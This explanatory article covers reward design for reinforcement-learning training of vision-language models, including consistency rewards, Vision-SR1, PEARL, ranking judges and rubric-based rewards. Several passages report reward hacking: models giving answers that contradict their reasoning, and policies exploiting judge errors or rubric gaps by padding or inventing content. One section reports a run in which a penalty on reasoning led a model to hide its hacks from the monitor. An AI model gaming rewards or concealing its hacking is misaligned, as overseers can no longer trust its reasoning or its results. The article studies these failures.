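A similar loop worked for generated images, with an object detector checking whether each picture matched its prompt. On 160 difficult prompts, a picture chosen at random from 12 passed the check 76.5% of the time. Choosing with the retrained 8B head raised the pass rate by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3), though the size of the gain is uncertain.

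These results concern selection among finished outputs, but the researchers also used DPO to train the 2-billion-parameter policy on its own responses. The share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 44.6% to 41.4% when the verifiers chose the preferred responses, and to 41.2% when the choice was random. When a head trained on edits chose the pairs, the share fell to 39.0%, but the captions also became 7% shorter. So there is little evidence yet that training a policy on the verifiers' labels improves it, even though the labels improved the head's choice of captions.

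## How can rewards cover reasoning steps and open-ended answers?

An answer checker checks only the final answer, so a model can receive full reward for an answer that its own reasoning contradicts. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the model works out that X = −11 and then submits 10. This matches the answer key, so the reward is 1, and GRPO reinforces the faulty derivation along with the answer.

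Such contradictions became more common during training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for correct answers only and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. An AI judge compared the conclusion of each response's reasoning with its final answer. The two disagreed in 6% of responses at step 60 and 19% at step 140. Most of these final answers were wrong, but the share with a correct answer and contradictory reasoning also grew, from 2% to 6% over the whole run.

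Accuracy rose from 49.0% before training to 53.6% afterwards. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%, after peaking at about 51% between steps 20 and 30. Answers contradicted the reasoning more often in a 3-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one, but the rate rose during training at both sizes.

Checking only that the reasoning agrees with the answer can also miss misread images. In the toy shop example, the response describes a red line that peaks in the fourth quarter and answers "Q4". It counts as consistent because the reasoning supports the answer, even though the chart has no red line. The misreadings that Cho and colleagues found behind correct answers are errors of this kind.

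### Misleading captions and planted reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested how easily text can mislead models trained by reinforcement learning. They asked five open models, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, simple questions about images, such as which side of an object faces the camera. In one test, the prompt included a false caption that pointed to a wrong option. In another, the researchers wrote a false opening for the model's reasoning and let the model continue.

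Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. Accuracy partly recovered when the caption ended with a remark that it might be wrong. Adding an "I'm not sure" option usually made accuracy worse. With a false caption, the models chose that option only 0.3–9.9% of the time on average, less often than they were misled.

Some models kept their accuracy despite the planted reasoning, but they often gave a correct answer after reasoning that supported a different one. The models that best resisted false text also contradicted themselves most often, even on unaltered questions. These measurements are fairly reliable, since three AI judges all agreed on 89–94% of the responses.

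The researchers also made the models answer without reasoning first. Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 cases, fell by at most 2.3 points in 12, and stayed the same in one. The written reasoning therefore did little to improve accuracy on these simple questions, although the models were less certain without it.

Four closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and contradicted themselves less often than the open models. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers could only instruct the closed models to begin with the false reasoning. It still suggests the weakness comes from how developers trained the open models rather than from the tasks.

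### Paying only for consistent reasoning

One remedy is to reward a correct answer only if the reasoning agrees with it. Zhao and colleagues tried this in GRPO runs on spatial, counting and geometry questions. The ordinary reward raised accuracy, but the reasoning generally became less consistent with the answers. The new reward kept them aligned.

They also wanted the model to resist false text, so in some runs they altered 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Equal shares of these got a true caption, a false caption, a true opening for the reasoning or a false one. They mixed true and false text so that the model wouldn't learn to distrust every caption. With the ordinary reward, training on this mixture made the model much more resistant to false captions but less so to false reasoning, and consistency still declined.

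Combining the altered questions with the consistency reward failed. When the added text was true, a model could follow it and earn full reward, because the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it. The model came to rely on this shortcut and didn't learn to tell true text from false. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets, so small differences in these experiments are weak evidence.

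### Answering again from a written description

A reward can also test whether the model has extracted the necessary information from the image. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this by making the model answer each question twice. In the first pass, the model sees the image and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second, it gets only the question and the description. If it reaches the correct answer again, the description earns a reward of 1.

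If a question asks which of four bars in a chart is tallest, the description "a bar chart of sales" would probably earn no reward, because the second pass would have no heights to compare. A description that gives all four heights would let it find the tallest. The method needs no human labels for descriptions and no separate judge, but it increased the time for 20 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model from 10.5 hours to about 13.

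However, the reward measures whether a description is sufficient, not whether it is true. The invented red line with a peak in the fourth quarter is enough to produce the answer "Q4", so it would earn both rewards. A description could also state the answer for the second pass to copy. If the question mentions a toy shop, the second pass might guess the Christmas quarter even with an empty description. Developers could detect this last problem by running the second pass without a description and checking how often it still answers correctly.

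Independent results for Vision-SR1 are mixed. The paper on PEARL, a rival method, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2% on six reasoning benchmarks with Vision-SR1, compared with 34.8% with ordinary GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Vision-SR1 scored 42.1%, below GRPO's 44.2%. Differences in data may explain part of these results, because Vision-SR1 has its own training set of 47,000 examples.

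### Checking perception before reasoning

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEARL, a method that tests perception with separate questions. A comparison of errors on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, motivated the method. Ordinary GRPO greatly reduced reasoning errors there but left perception errors almost unchanged.

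Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a short checklist of factual questions for each problem. For the toy shop chart, the questions might be how many bars there are, how high the tallest one is and whether the third is higher than the second. The answers are short enough for a rule to check. During training, the policy answers the whole checklist five times without writing out any reasoning, and the share of correct answers is its perception score p.

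If p is 0, the policy skips the main problem. Otherwise it produces five full responses to the problem, and the method multiplies each advantage A by a factor that depends on p:

A′ = A × min(p, 0.5)

With three questions and five attempts, there are 15 answers to check. If 3 are right, p is 0.2 and the update is a fifth of its usual size. If 12 are right, p is 0.8, but the cap limits the factor to 0.5. The policy also gets a direct reward for the checklist answers, weighted at 0.1 in the objective.

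The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks. PAPO is another method for strengthening visual grounding, and the table gives the better of its two versions at each size.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.8 | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 34.8 | 44.2 |
| DAPO | 36.6 | 45.1 |
| Vision-SR1 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| PAPO | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| PEARL | 39.8 | 47.9 |

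PEARL had the best average at both model sizes. It led DAPO by about 3 points. DAPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO because PEARL borrows DAPO's practice of filtering out groups that provide no learning signal. For the small model, PEARL led PAPO by only 0.6 points. On WeMath, PEARL reduced both kinds of error.

The gate is weak, because one correct answer out of 15 opens it. The multiplier has more effect, since it would then shrink the update to a fifteenth of its usual size. But both depend on how well the policy reads the image when it answers the checklist, and they treat every response to the main problem alike. A policy could count the bars correctly for the checklist, then describe a red line in its reasoning and still get the full update. Zhang and colleagues assume that policies that ignore the image will tend to have low perception scores. That is plausible for a model that can't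 read the chart, but less so for one that can read it and takes a shortcut anyway.

### Ranking the responses that passed

Jia and colleagues instead judge the reasoning of the actual responses. A rule first removes every response with a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, then reads the remaining responses together and sorts them into ranks by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If K responses passed, each one gets the score

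s = (number ranked lower + ½ × number tied) / (K − 1)

The method subtracts the average score of the correct responses from each correct response's score, then adds the result to the usual reward of 1. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal second, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The four wrong responses get 0.

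Under ordinary GRPO, all four correct responses would have an advantage of +1. With the ranking, A gets +1.79, B and C get +0.89, and D gets 0, so training no longer reinforces D's reasoning. If six of the eight responses were correct, the one ranked last would have a negative advantage. A correct response's reward is never below 0.5, though, so the judge can't give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one.

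The researchers compared this with two other ways to score reasoning. One used a process reward model, which is trained to mark each reasoning step as right or wrong. The other had GPT-OSS-20B score each response on its own, from 0 to 1. The table shows percentages of all test questions.

| Reward | Correct | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
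| Answer only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Answer and process reward model | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Answer and separate scores | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Both uses of the AI judge removed most of the contradictions. The process reward model kept them from increasing much, but it also eliminated almost all the gain in accuracy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the policy's responses became too different from those the process reward model was trained on.

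The case for ranking over separate scores is weaker. The 2.4-point difference in the last column is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. Over four repeats of judging the same responses, rewards also varied less with ranking, with an average variance of 0.016 compared with 0.026 for separate scores. But wrong responses always get a ranking reward of 0, so including them in the average could account for much of this difference. Ranking does have a clear practical advantage, because it needs one call to the judge per prompt instead of eight.

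GPT-OSS-20B can't see the image, which leaves a loophole. For the separate scores, its instructions said not to count a detail as an error if it could plausibly come from the image and nothing in the text contradicted it. This rule helps avoid penalizing true observations, but it also lets an invented red line pass, and a fluent account of a chart that doesn't exist could score higher than a clumsy account of the real one. The measure of consistency doesn't check the reasoning against the image either, so these results show that the reasoning fits the answers better, but not that it fits the images.

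### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

A reward that scores the reasoning may also change what a model writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

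If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, it would have hacked 11 tasks silently at the start and 46 out of 126 at the end. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer.

In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that the penalty caused the silence, although comparing two runs can't rule out other differences.

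The finding applies most directly to rewards for consistent or well-ranked reasoning. A policy can satisfy them by reasoning soundly, or by finding the answer some other way and then writing a derivation that leads to it. A judge that reads only the finished text can't distinguish the two. PEARL is less exposed to this problem because its perception reward scores short factual answers, not the reasoning. Vision-SR1 scores the description by whether a second pass can answer the question from it, which gives the model no reason to avoid particular words. But the description may still have little to do with how the model found its first answer.

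### Marking an open-ended answer against a rubric

All these methods start from a question with a known answer. A request to describe a photo has none, so developers may write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an AI judge marks one by one as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight, and a negative weight marks something the response should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues use the reward

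R = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

where negative weights count as positive in the sums. Suppose a photo shows a dog catching a frisbee on a beach while two people watch, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a dog is catching a frisbee | 4 | met | met |
| Says that the setting is a beach | 2 | met | met |
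| Says that two people are watching | 1 | not met | met |
| Describes something not in the photo | −3 | avoided | present |

Caption A is "A dog catches a frisbee on a beach." It earns (4 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 0.9. Caption B adds the two people but also a child building a sandcastle, who isn't in the photo. It earns (4 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 0.7.

This reward can go wrong in two ways. First, the judge can make a mistake. If it fails to detect that there is no child, caption B earns 1.0 and beats caption A. A better judge would fix this. Second, the rubric can have a gap. If nobody had written the fourth criterion, caption B would earn 7/7, or 1.0, and caption A 6/7, or 0.86, even if the judge made no mistakes.

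In this example, a text-only judge can decide whether a caption mentions a beach, but it would need the image to check whether a child is in the photo. Criteria that name specific content therefore give the judge part of the visual evidence as text, as the captions did for LLaVA-RLHF's reward model.

### Judge failures

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately in text models that answered medical and science questions. To detect judge failures, they had a panel of three models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same responses against the same rubrics as the training judge. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, though the panel is still an imperfect standard.

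The candidates for training judge varied widely in how often they agreed with the panel's majority. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% in medicine and 68% in science, and almost all its errors were criteria it marked as met when the panel disagreed.

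The medical results described earlier also held in science. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 63% to 75% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 19% and 28%. These figures probably underestimate the share of wrong credits, because they leave out any that only one or two panel members rejected.

The weaker judge also led to worse results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical responses. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

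The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the response didn't say. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. In the beach example, a judge might make the first type of mistake if the criterion asked for two people watching from the left and the caption mentioned two people but not that they were watching from the left.

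GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. This suggests some ways to write better rubrics, such as splitting a criterion with several parts into separate criteria.

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses and compute how probable each one is with and without the rubric:

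Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric

The difference is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to respond as if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's scores had peaked. A developer could therefore stop training when Δ stops rising.

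### Gaps in the rubric

To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges that had it with judges that assessed overall quality without it. They used a policy trained with the stronger judge to reduce the effect of judge failures. The judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original.

The trained model improved mainly on completeness and on criteria for mentioning particular content. Its factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. Longer responses with more claims tended to meet more criteria but have lower overall quality. This evidence is correlational, but if most criteria reward the presence of some content, the model has an incentive to write more, because each extra sentence may meet another criterion and won't lower the score unless the rubric penalizes errors or padding.

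Captions create the same incentive. A policy trained on the beach rubric without its fourth criterion could mention people, dogs, boats and birds in every beach photo and earn points whenever one of them appeared. A negative criterion for invented content would discourage this only if the judge reliably compared the text with the photo. Many AI judges don't lower their scores when the image doesn't match the response.

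### Combining exact checks with judged scores

When part of a task has an exact answer and part doesn't, developers can use a hybrid reward that combines a rule with a judge or reward model. How they combine the two affects what the policy learns. The simplest way is to add the scores, as Jia and colleagues did with the separate scores for reasoning, but on hard questions the judge's scores alone can then determine the update. If all eight answers are wrong, but the judge gives four of them 0.8 for their reasoning and the others 0.3, GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1, which makes the update as strong as if four answers had been right.

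Rewarding some wrong answers more than others for better reasoning could help if that reasoning is closer to a solution, but it could do harm if the reasoning is only better written. The ranking method avoids this risk by giving every wrong answer 0, so the model learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong. The method still provides a signal for groups in which every answer is right, where an answer check alone provides none.

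Adding scores also hides which part of a response earned the reward. A response with a correct answer and an inadequate description totals 1, and so does one with a wrong answer and an adequate description, so GRPO treats them as equally good. In Vision-SR1, Li and colleagues therefore compute separate advantages for the answer and the description and combine them only in the final update, with equal weight.

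Hybrid rewards can also help when neither part is exact. In the image-generation experiments by Ban and colleagues, preference votes and a checklist worked better together than either did alone, apparently because each caught some of what the other missed. Combining two scores doesn't help with errors that both miss. In the toy shop example, a rule that checks for "Q4" and a text-only judge that rates the reasoning would both accept the red line, because neither has access to the chart.
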